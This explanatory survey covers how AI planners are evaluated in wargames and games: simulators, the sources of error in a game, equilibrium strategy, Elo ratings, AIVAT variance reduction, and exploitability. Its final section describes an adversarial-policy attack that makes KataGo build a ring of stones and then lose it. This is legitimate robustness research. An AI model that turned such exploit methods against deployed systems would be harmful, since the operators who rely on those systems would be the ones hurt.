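# Evaluating AI planning in strategic simulations and wargames

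## The parts of a test: planner, simulator, data and umpire

A wargame is a representation of armed conflict in which people on opposing sides make decisions and face the consequences, without moving real forces. Armies have played such games since the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reisswitz, wrote rules for fighting battles on a map. Black and Darken (2024) collected definitions from several organisations and found that they vary. Most keep the central feature of the American wargame designer Peter Perla's definition, which is that the players' decisions change the course of events, which in turn changes what the players have to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses nearly the same wording.

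A planner is the system that chooses the moves or writes the plan. The simulator is the set of rules or the program that determines what follows from a move. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes a model, which represents a system or process, from a simulation, which runs models forward through time. It adds that a simulation may serve as the engine of a wargame but is not itself a wargame, because a wargame needs players. Older writers assumed these players were human, and by that standard a match between two programs is only a simulation. Whatever the name, AI planners now take a player's place, and people want to know how well they plan.

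Researchers test AI planners in games because nobody can repeat a real war. Marine Corps University plans a tournament from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 in which service members will play against an AI opponent from a company named Strategy Robot. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that the games will run on the wargaming software Command Professional Edition. The Marine Corps says the AI generates and adapts courses of action (complete candidate plans) rather than following a script. If the AI wins most of its games, it may be a better planner than the service members it played. It may also have won because the software overrates a weapon it happened to favour, or because the scoring rewards something no commander would want.

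### Exact games and games that represent something

Chess and Go have exact and complete rules and don't represent anything outside the game, so a simulator of either game is accurate if it follows the rules. Programmers can still code a rule wrongly, but anyone can find and correct the mistake by comparing the code with the printed rules.

This changes once the pieces represent something. Around 1800 several European inventors turned chess into a war game by colouring the squares as rivers, marshes and mountains. Rivers then ran in straight lines and bent at right angles, and a single unit filled a square even where the square stood for a square mile. These features are not faults in a board game, but they made the board a poor picture of a battlefield. An officer who practised river crossings on it would have learned something about rivers, but also some lessons that were true only of the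 grid.

Computer combat models have the same mixed character. Their rules are as definite as those of chess, since the same orders and random numbers always give the same result, but each rule is somebody's account of how missiles, radars and crews behave. In more open-ended games, players write their moves in words ("persuade the neighbouring state to close its ports") and somebody has to judge what happens. In a matrix game, a player states an action and argues for why it should succeed. *Wargaming Types and Methods* (Mouat, 2025) arranges military games along a similar range, with matrix games towards the end that favours original thought and computer-assisted games towards the end that favours analytical precision.

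How hard a game is to play is separate from whether it represents real combat. In *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) compared the features of popular test games with those of military wargames. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while they estimated that a player of the commercial wargame Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations has ten billion or more possible orders. They judged the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 closer to wargames on such features than chess or Go. StarCraft is still an exact game, because its armies represent no real armies. Beating the best human players at it is evidence that a program can cope with many units and hidden information, but not evidence about real combat.

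Black and Darken attribute the gap between competitive games and real wargames mainly to complexity, and wargames do have more possible starting positions and continuations. Faster computers and better algorithms may narrow this part of the gap. The other part is that a wargame can be wrong about its subject, which neither of these advances fixes.

### One move through the chain

An invented example shows where the errors can enter. A planner commands the Blue side's ships, which carry 40 missiles, and has to attack a Red carrier group. It can either fire all 40 missiles at once or fire them in two waves of 20.

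The scenario data are the facts that people feed to the simulator, such as force sizes, weapon ranges and hit probabilities. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing, which describes a new wargaming system, lists 22,000 platforms and 1.2 million data points. Some of the data are estimates. For example, before anyone plays, analysts might estimate that the Red escorts can stop 24 incoming missiles in one wave and enter that figure in a database. If the escorts can really stop 36, the game contains a data error, and the simulator may give a wrong answer even if it works exactly as its builders intended. Data can also mislead when they give players more complete information than a real commander would have. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), which examines each element of a wargame for causes of failure, includes this among them.

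The simulator then turns data and moves into outcomes. Its only rule here is subtraction: the escorts stop up to 24 missiles per wave and the rest hit. The single salvo gives 40 − 24 = 16 hits, and the two waves give none. Real combat models use many equations, including ones for detection and attrition, but still leave out a great deal. Suppose this simulator omits electronic jamming, which in reality would divert half the missiles before the escorts fired. Only 20 would arrive, the escorts would stop them all, and the single salvo would also score no hits. This is model error, a fault in the simulator's structure or rules, including an omission, and correcting the figure of 24 would not fix it.

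Model error also arises when designers reuse a model for a purpose its builders did not intend. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a simple air-combat model, built to provide input to a detailed logistics model, that somebody later puts at the centre of a game about air combat. The model may have been adequate for its original purpose.

An objective converts the outcomes into a score. If the score counts hits, the single salvo wins by 16 to 0. But Blue's government may also want missiles left over for the following week, or an end to the fighting before a third country joins in, and a count of hits doesn't measure either. Objective error occurs when the score or victory condition fails to capture what the users want. Weuve and colleagues discuss this problem as unstated victory conditions, and give the example of a player who wins the game by starting a global war. Human players, particularly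 those with tactical jobs, sometimes miss limits that designers tend to consider common sense. A search program has only the score to guide it, so it has no way to infer those limits.

Whether a scoring rule is suitable depends on the purpose of the test, as the Marine Corps tournament shows. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), the organisers will average each player's five best scores in each of two scenarios, one a fight between carrier groups and the other a drone swarm. Players must complete at least five games per scenario and may get to play more. Someone who gambles in twenty games and succeeds in five can therefore finish above a steadier player. This seems a sensible rule for a contest that encourages people to experiment, but it would be a bad way to find the commander least likely to lose a fleet.

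Once the data, simulator and objective are set, the planner searches for the plan that scores best. If it chooses the two waves when the single salvo was available and scores higher in the simulator, it has made a planner error. A more thorough search would fix that error, but not the wrong 24 or the missing jammers.

Every plan also includes a guess about what the opponent will do. The estimate of 16 hits depends on Red keeping its carriers within range. If Red would withdraw on sighting Blue's ships, the mistake is in the assumption about Red's behavior, and better data on Red's escorts would not reveal it. Human staffs make this mistake too. Black and Darken complain that course-of-action analysis mostly assesses friendly plans, with very little attention to how an adversary with its own objectives might react.

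A Go program scored on winning can choose badly or misjudge its opponent, but it has no facts about the world to get wrong. In a wargame, a bad result may come from the planner, the model, the data, the objective or the assumed opponent, and often from more than one of them. This is why Weuve and colleagues repeat Perla's advice to treat models as ways to move play along rather than as measures of a player's success. Grading an AI planner by its simulated results goes against that advice. Testers may have to do it anyway, because they often have no other way to grade the planner, but they then need to scrutinize the simulator as closely as the planner.

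### Umpires

A simulator rarely covers everything players try, and an umpire, or adjudicator, rules on the rest. In von Reisswitz's game the players wrote orders on paper, and the umpire moved the pieces, rolled dice and read the losses from tables. This is rigid umpiring, in which the rules fix the result and the umpire applies them. It was slow, and in 1876 the Prussian general Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed free umpiring, in which the umpire decides by his own judgement. According to the website OpAnalytics, this worked well when the umpires had considerable experience. In semi-rigid umpiring the rules give a result and the umpire may change it. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* sorts the three styles by how much of a ruling comes from the referees rather than the game system. Computer combat models are also rigid, according to OpAnalytics, but their rules are in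 algorithms and data, and the players see only a screen.

Rigid umpiring repeats any error in the tables consistently, so a critic can look for it. Free umpiring lets the umpire's own beliefs about war influence the outcome. The Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", and the same concern applies when the umpire is a language model.

Human judgement also affects games that use simulation. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a game at the U.S. Naval War College with over 700 participants, in which software helped to work out which ships each side could find and track. Such simulations need precise locations, courses, speeds and salvo sizes, which the commanders did not supply because they were making decisions at a higher level. A few players, called the Battle Watch, therefore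 filled in the tactical detail minute by minute while the simulation ran, within the limits of the commanders' written orders. Analysts then had to separate the commanders' decisions from those of the Battle Watch.

An AI planner that gives its plan in general terms would raise the same problem. If someone else decides how the ships sail and when they fire, a lost ship may be weak evidence about the plan. Compton and colleagues also warn that designers can gradually start to shape the turns and orders around what their software can process, so that the game no longer addresses the question it was meant to answer.

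### How planners differ

A search planner copies the current position in the simulator, plays a candidate move forward, records the score, then goes back and tries another. Goodman and colleagues stress that this requires a simulator that runs fast and is easy to copy, and that it produces intelligent play without any training. When there are too many options to try, programmers can give the planner a menu of scripts to choose from, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar". This makes the search faster by orders of magnitude but less flexible, because the best move may not be in any script.

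Most of the computation for a trained policy happens before the game begins. In self-play, a program plays a very large number of games against versions of itself and learns to favour choices that led to wins, so that it can respond immediately in an actual game. In 2020, Goodman and colleagues roughly estimated that a single training run of AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, would cost $250,000 or more. Some systems combine a trained policy with search.

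A language model can write a plan from a description of the situation, without using the simulator. It draws on what people have written about war, so it may suggest a move that the simulator can't represent or that the ships couldn't carry out. Search and self-play, by contrast, get all their information about combat from the simulator. If the simulator doesn't include jamming, their plans won't either.

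### Military use in 2026

The Air Force's WarMatrix brings most of these parts together. Its briefing shows a database, a simulation framework (AFSIM) that generates engagement outcomes, a component for producing courses of action using game theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a language-model tool for research, planning and analysis. The briefing's roadmap lists the automatic production of courses of action and play between users and an AI as lines of development. The Air Force first used the system operationally in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on March 27, 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part, simulation informed the adjudication, and human judgement remained central to both planning and adjudication. The game produced findings on future concepts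 and force design for the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff.

Lawhead, an Air Force official, said in remarks published by the American training and simulation association NTSA that WarMatrix was "not going to be just a war gaming solution". He said squadrons now plan their missions separately and cannot simulate the coming night's mission together. He wants WarMatrix to make that possible.

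## What it means for a move to be correct

A squadron that could simulate the coming night's mission would still need a standard for choosing a plan. The right plan could be the one that is best in the simulator, best against the opponent the planner meets, safest against any opponent, or best in the real world. A plan can meet one of these standards and fail the other three, so anyone who calls an AI's move correct has to say which standard they mean.

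### The convoy game

A small invented game shows how the standards differ. Blue has to send a supply convoy along the north or south road. Red has enough troops to ambush one road, and neither side learns the other's choice in advance. The table gives the chance that the convoy gets through.

| | Red ambushes north | Red ambushes south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue goes north | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Blue goes south | 0.8 | 0.4 |

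Blue wants to maximize this chance and Red wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Real commanders have faced similar choices. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) describes how American radio intercepts in early 1943 revealed when a Japanese invasion fleet would sail from Rabaul to Lae, but not whether it would pass north or south of the island of New Britain.

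A strategy is a rule for choosing a move. The rule can be fixed, such as "always south", or mixed, such as "north one time in three, at random". Below, u(x, y) is the chance of getting through when Blue uses strategy x and Red uses strategy y.

### Four standards

If the simulator comes with a scripted Red that always ambushes north, "always south" earns 0.8, the most Blue can earn. This strategy is model-optimal, meaning it gives the highest u(x, y) when the simulator supplies both the probabilities and Red's behaviour.

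Now a human takes over Red, notices the pattern and moves the ambush to the south road. "Always south" drops to 0.4, while going north would earn 0.9. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against what the opponent is doing. A strategy's regret is how much less it earns than a best response, or the maximum of u(x′, y) over every available x′, minus u(x, y). "Always south" has a regret of zero against the scripted Red and 0.5 against the human, even though the convoy's strategy hasn't changed. South is the best response when Red ambushes north more than 5/11 of the time, and north is the best response below that threshold.

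Blue may have no idea what Red will do, and may then want the strategy whose worst case is least bad. Let p be the chance that Blue goes north. If Red ambushes north, the convoy gets through with chance 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.6p. If Red ambushes south, the chance is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.5p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worse of the two is as high as it can be when they are equal:

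0.8 − 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.5p, which gives p = 4/11.

Blue should therefore go north 4/11 of the time, for example by drawing from eleven slips of paper with four marked "north". The convoy then has about a 0.58 chance of getting through, whatever Red does. The same calculation shows that Red should ambush the north road 5/11 of the time, which limits Blue to a 0.58 chance on either road. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and 0.58 is the value of the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, John von Neumann first proved in 1928 that zero-sum games of this kind have such a solution. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) specifies that the guarantee is an average. A Blue who plays perfectly still loses about 42 convoys in 100.

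Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. "Always south" guarantees only 0.40, so its exploitability is 0.58 − 0.40, or about 0.18. Exploitability is 0.38 for "always north" and 0.08 for tossing a fair coin. Some papers, including *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), instead report the average over both players. If Blue always goes south and Red always ambushes north, Blue's exploitability is 0.18 and Red's is 0.22, so the reported average would be 0.20. Readers comparing programs need to check which definition each paper uses.

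A safe strategy can earn less than one that exploits a predictable opponent. Against a Red who always ambushes north, the equilibrium mixture earns 0.58, which is 0.22 less than "always south" would earn. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calls this extra amount the gain, and describes a strategy as ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Blue can compromise by going north one time in five, which earns 0.68 against this Red and at least 0.5 against any Red, for a gain of 0.10 and an exploitability of 0.08. Whether to accept that trade depends on how sure Blue is that Red will keep ambushing north.

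Military staffs make the same distinction when they ask whether to plan against an enemy's capabilities or its intentions. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, noted that American doctrine told commanders to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was able to do, and called this conservative. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, agrees, and accepts that a commander who correctly anticipates the enemy can gain more. In the convoy game, a staff that must pick one road by its worst case will pick south, which guarantees 0.4. The mixture raises the guarantee to 0.58, but only if Red can't find out which slip Blue drew.

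This guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum, and many conflicts are not. Cantwell's example is the 1991 Gulf War, after which the allies claimed to have met all their objectives and Saddam Hussein's government claimed victory because it had survived. Both sides in a nuclear crisis could lose nearly everything. Such games also have equilibria, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player a fixed value. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* points out that in a zero-sum game, two players who each pick from a different equilibrium still end up in equilibrium. In other games they may not. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

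The best plan in the real world is the one that would do best given the actual chances, the actual enemy and Blue's actual goals. All the calculations above took the table as given, but if floods have closed the north road, Blue should go south whatever the table implies. Nobody can directly calculate which plan meets this standard.

Chess and Go need fewer distinctions between senses of "correct", because they represent nothing outside the game, both players see the whole board, and a best strategy exists that involves no randomness. The remaining distinction is between playing safely against anyone and setting a trap that only a weak player would fall into.

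### Marking a single move

Suppose a tester sees an AI planner send one convoy north. The equilibrium strategy sends a convoy north 4/11 of the time, "always north" does so every time, and a coin flip does so half the time. Under the safest-against-anyone standard, the tester can't mark this single move right or wrong, and the same would be true if the convoy had gone south. If the tester knows Red's strategy, the move has a definite regret, but measuring regret against a known strategy applies a different standard.

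Game results may not reveal a bad strategy. Against a Red who ambushes north exactly 5/11 of the time, both roads give Blue an average score of 0.58, so the most exploitable Blue strategy scores as well on average as a perfect one. An ideal opponent in this game cannot expose a bad strategy because it never changes its own play to exploit it.

The tester therefore has to look at frequencies. Large errors show up quickly. An equilibrium player would go south ten times in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so a run of ten is good evidence of a fixed habit. But telling the 4/11 mixture from a fair coin takes roughly a hundred convoys. Even the right frequencies aren't enough if the order is predictable. A Blue who repeatedly sends four convoys north and then seven south matches the equilibrium proportions exactly. Once Red works out the cycle, it can ambush the correct road every time,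 and Blue's average falls to 0.33, which is worse than always going south. If the player is a computer program, testers may be able to read its probabilities directly, because many trained policies calculate one for each move before choosing.

Soldiers have used mixtures. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) retells an account of British convoys in Malaya, where insurgents could storm a convoy or snipe at it and the British chose between defensive formations. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade picked a hand to settle the formation. This works like a fair coin toss, which is seldom the exact solution. In the convoy game it would lower the guarantee by 0.08, far less than a fixed choice of formation would.

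Poker players face the same problem with bluffs. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* solves a common case in which a player who appears to hold the weaker hand considers betting anyway. Suppose the bet equals the pot and the player has a one-in-four chance of holding the winning hand. The player should bluff with one losing hand in six, and the opponent should call half the time. Out of 24 hands, the player then bets with the 6 winning hands and bluffs with 3 of the 18 losing ones. An opponent who calls all nine bets loses one pot on each of the six winning hands and wins two pots on each of the three bluffs. The opponent breaks even, the same as by folding, and so cannot exploit the player's strategy.

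A failed bluff may have been part of the best available strategy, even if on its own it looks like a bet wasted on a bad hand. Players who never bluff can expect good opponents to fold to every bet, so they earn 0.25 of a pot per hand, compared with 0.375 for the equilibrium player. Only a record of many hands, including the losing hands a player gave up, can show whether the player bluffs one time in six or every time.

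However, some single moves are plainly wrong. If Blue also had a coastal track with a 0.3 chance of success wherever Red waited, south would have better odds in both columns of the table, and no sensible mixture would include the coastal track. Similarly, in von Neumann's simplified model of poker, a player should bluff with the worst hands, so even one bluff with a middling hand is a mistake. A tester can therefore reject a move that belongs in no good strategy, but can't conclude from one fitting move that the player is following a good strategy.

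### Good decisions and good results

Suppose Blue learns for certain that Red is waiting on the north road. The convoy now has a 0.8 chance of getting through if it goes south and a 0.2 chance if it goes north. Going south is therefore the correct move, even if Blue then loses the convoy. A commander who goes north with the same information blunders, with a regret of 0.6 (the difference between the two chances), whether or not the convoy gets through.

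The argument for judging a decision this way is that a commander can act only on the information available at the time. No one can follow the rule "choose whatever turns out well" without knowing the result in advance. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". Its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Of 100 convoys sent south, about 80 will get through, compared with about 20 of 100 sent north.

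Whether a move is correct depends on the stakes as well as the odds. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes a poker player's correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, and reports that players use "resulting" as a term of disapproval for judging a decision by how it turned out. Players are right to avoid resulting, but the definition is too narrow because it leaves out the stakes. In the bluffing example, a caller who wins only one time in three breaks even, and would make money if the pot were slightly larger.

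People find it hard to ignore results when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to read descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated, and rate the thinking behind each one from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. One likely reason for the difference is that Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

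Outcomes can still be evidence about the quality of a decision, and Baron and Hershey don't claim otherwise. If a judge doesn't know what a commander knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that the commander ignored a warning. A series of similar decisions can also show that the assumed odds were wrong. If 60 of 100 convoys on the supposedly safe road fail to arrive, the assumed probability of 0.8 needs correcting. Some of this is easier with AI planners, because testers can record everything a planner received and run the same decision thousands of times with different random numbers. Repeated runs average out luck within the simulator, but they can't show whether the simulator's odds are wrong.

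A correct move can also come from bad reasoning. For example, a planner might always take the shorter road, which in this case is the south one. When Red waits in the north, going south has zero regret. To find the fault, a tester has to move the ambush to the south and see that the planner still goes south, now with a regret of 0.5.

Observers can get the reasoning wrong too. The German defeat near Avranches in 1944, which Haywood analysed, became a standard example of game theory in war. Historians had credited the victory to the American commander's foresight. O'Neill reports that documents released later showed the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* describes how such facts changed the interpretation of Haywood's case. A commander who has read the enemy's orders needs only the best response to them, rather than a move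 that protects against several possibilities. The American commander's move may have been right whether or not he knew the orders, but if he did know them, it can't serve as an example of good judgement under uncertainty.

The hardest moves to judge are those that work only against a weak opponent. "Always south" is the best reply to the scripted Red but a poor strategy against an attentive one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that have learned one opponent's flaws, so it measures exploitability. Even so, a commander should often take advantage of a flaw. A planner that goes south after seeing Red ambush the north road twenty times, and would switch if Red did, has used evidence well. Until Red changes, its moves look identical to those of a planner that would go south whatever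 Red did.

### Crises that happen only once

Judging a move by its expected value requires probabilities, and in a unique crisis nobody can check them. A commander who promised an 80 percent chance of success and failed can always say that this was the one time in five. The failure is evidence against the claim, because failure would be three and a half times as likely if the true chance of success were 30 percent rather than 80. But that would rarely settle an argument between people who disagreed strongly beforehand.

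Game theory removes part of the difficulty. O'Neill points out that its founders developed equilibria so that a player would not have to assume how likely each enemy move was. Blue's 4/11 comes from the table alone. But in a crisis, the four probabilities in the table may be just as hard to check as the likelihood of Red's moves.

Cantwell also objects that mixed strategies work over many repetitions and battles rarely repeat, although he notes that convoys and flights do. This seems only half right, because mixing protects even a single convoy. If Blue chooses the convoy's road by a hidden random draw, the convoy has a 0.58 chance of getting through, even if Red has studied Blue's habits for years. Anyone else would need to see repeated convoys to verify that Blue was really mixing, or that 0.58 was the true figure.

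Cantwell's example shows that an unchecked number can look precise. He modelled the German position before the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 with four German courses of action and six Russian ones. He ranked the 24 combinations from worst to best and used the ranks as payoffs. A computer program then calculated that the Germans should defend along the river Vistula 92.3 percent of the time. Ranks give the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, so other payoffs in the same order could produce a different percentage. The Germans actually attacked and destroyed one of the two Russian armies. Their victory doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, because a poor decision can succeed by luck.

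Analysts can still ask how wrong a probability would have to be to change the decision. If one adviser puts the chance that Red is waiting in the north at 60 percent and another puts it at 90, both should send the convoy south, because both estimates are above 5/11. If their estimates are 40 and 50 percent, they will disagree about the road, but the wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by only 0.05 or 0.06. The choice is hard when estimates run from 10 percent to 90, because either road could be a serious mistake. Blue then has a good reason to prefer the mixture, provided the advisers agree on the payoffs in the table.

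## Measuring a planner by its results

A tester who can't score a planner's moves individually can still have it play many games and count the wins. That count depends on the opponent's skill as well as the planner's. Winning nine in ten games against beginners may take less skill than winning half against champions, and over a few games either result could be luck.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

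Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, try to allow for the strength of the opponents. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the score. If A is rated R_A and B is rated R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After each game A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K at 20, beating an equal adds 10 points, but beating someone rated 400 points lower adds less than 2. Only the gaps mean anything. A rating of 2,000 in one group of programs may stand for a different strength from 2,000 in another group, unless some players have competed in both.

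A planner that wins 52 percent of its games is about 14 Elo points stronger than its opponent, and it takes thousands of games to show this. If two players are exactly even and no game is drawn, luck gives either one's win rate over n games a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Over 100 games that is 5 percentage points, so 52 wins is an ordinary result for an even player. By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from even, which happens by luck about one time in twenty. For a lead of 2 points to reach that line,

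1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.02, which gives n = 2,401.

Even then, a planner whose true win rate is 52 percent would miss the threshold about half the time. A tester needs about 4,900 games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its advantage, but only about 200 for a planner that wins 60 percent, because the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the planner's lead over 50 percent.

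A program can play 4,900 games against another program if the simulator is fast. But Goodman and colleagues describe large military wargames with tens to hundreds of participants, which nobody could run thousands of times. Even wargames for equipment purchases, where organisers repeat a tightly controlled scenario to compare options, rarely involve enough human play to detect a small advantage.

### Removing the luck

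The calculation above gives every game equal weight. In poker the stakes vary from hand to hand, and one big pot can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Hidden information adds to the noise, because a result depends on the cards the opponent happened to hold and because good players choose some of their moves at random.

In 2015 a poker program named Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider this a huge margin, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Winnings vary widely from hand to hand, with a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds in the paper's own test games. If Claudico's hands varied as much, the margin of error over 80,000 of them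 would be about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, about as large as the loss.

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues propose, corrects each result for luck before averaging. In the convoy game from the previous section, suppose Blue sends its convoy north 4/11 of the time, Red is waiting in the north, and Blue draws a slip marked "north" and loses the convoy. The raw score is 0. The convoy had a 0.2 chance of getting through on that road, so the tester adds 0.2 for its bad luck there. Before the draw, Blue's chance against a northern ambush was 0.58, and drawing "north" cut it to 0.2, so the tester adds a further 0.38. The corrected score is 0.58. If Blue had drawn "south" and the convoy had got through, the tester would have subtracted 0.2 for good luck on the road and 0.22 for a good draw, which gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.22 = 0.58 again. Every trial gives the same corrected score, so the tester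 needs only one.

This works perfectly only because the table gives the exact chances. In a real game the tester has to estimate the value of each situation, and the estimates will often be wrong. Wrong estimates leave more noise in the results, but they don't bias the average toward either side. Each correction is the average estimated value before a random event, minus the estimated value after the outcome that occurred, and over many trials these differences cancel. If a tester's estimates were as far off as 0.9 for the north road and 0.1 for the south, the method would subtract 0.51 in 4 trials out of 11 and add 0.29 in the other 7, which averages to zero.

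To correct for a player's random choices, the tester has to know how likely that player was to make each choice. AIVAT works even if the tester knows only one player's strategy. An opponent can't see that player's cards and would have acted the same way if the cards had been different, so AIVAT also averages over all the hands the player might have held, weighting each by how likely it was given the betting.

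Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. It reduced the standard deviation by 68 percent, so about a tenth as many hands were needed for the same precision. In a much smaller poker game, with nearly perfect estimates, the reduction was 99.8 percent. That reduction fell to between 48 and 75 percent when one player was a program that called or raised at random, because the estimates came from games between good players.

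AIVAT has since reversed the apparent result of a famous match, a series of games in which Pluribus, a six-player poker program, finished with a net loss against five humans at a time. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that AIVAT nevertheless showed Pluribus to be superhuman. They accept that finding, but use the same 10,000 hands to show how someone could abuse the method. The proof that the corrections cancel assumes that the tester fixed the estimates in advance. When Kim and Sandholm instead tuned the estimates on the hands they were evaluating, to make the results as steady as possible, all fourteen players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. That is impossible, since one player's winnings are another's losses, and poker players consider even a twentieth of that rate immense.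 By tuning for statistical significance instead, they could make the same hands appear to prove either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. They recommend fixing the estimates before seeing the data.

They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to a further 43 percent, at the risk of some bias.

The same kind of correction should be possible in a computer combat model, which calculates the chance of each missile hit, if the planner reports the probabilities behind its moves. It would be much harder with a human umpire who rules without stating odds. Like repeated runs, the correction removes only the effects of luck, so any errors in the simulator's odds remain.

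### Strong programs with large weaknesses

A precise win rate against one set of opponents may reveal little about how the planner would fare against an opponent who had studied it. In poker, a program's exploitability is how much it would lose to the best possible reply. No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate this exactly, but *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a way to find a lower bound with little computation.

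Local best response plays ordinary hands against the program under test, with access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method increases the probability of the hands that the program would have played that way and lowers the others. It then chooses the move with the highest expected winnings, assuming that neither side will bet again. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, calling costs 5, and the method calculates a 40 percent chance of winning. Calling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 chip, which is better than folding. For a raise, the calculation also includes the chance that the program folds immediately. Because the method makes only legal poker moves, a perfect opponent would win at least as much on average.

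The top three entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries, against local best response on 50,000 hands, each dealt twice with the positions swapped. Every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

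These programs were still good at poker by the competition's standard. They had worked out an equilibrium for a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Their rivals used the same approach and seem not to have found the mistakes this caused. The ranking by match results also differed from the ranking by exploitability. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

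A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but accounted for only a few bet sizes. When they limited their method to the same bet sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a perfect reply with those sizes would have won 0.09. When the method could choose from 56 sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand. A tester who stopped after the first attempt might have judged the program safe.

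All these programs date from 2016 or earlier. Libratus, a later program that Kim and Sandholm describe as superhuman, beat four professionals in a 20-day match. The professionals had plenty of time to look for weaknesses, so the result is better evidence than a short match would be, but it still doesn't measure Libratus's exploitability.

### The attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for such weaknesses in Go, where they might be rarer than in poker because both players see everything. It tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

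Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could look up KataGo's response to any position but had no access to the network's weights. It faced steadily stronger versions, because it would otherwise have lost every game and learned little.

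The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo running without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo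 lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateur players can beat this attacker easily, so it doesn't win by being better at Go. A Go expert on the research team studied its games, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

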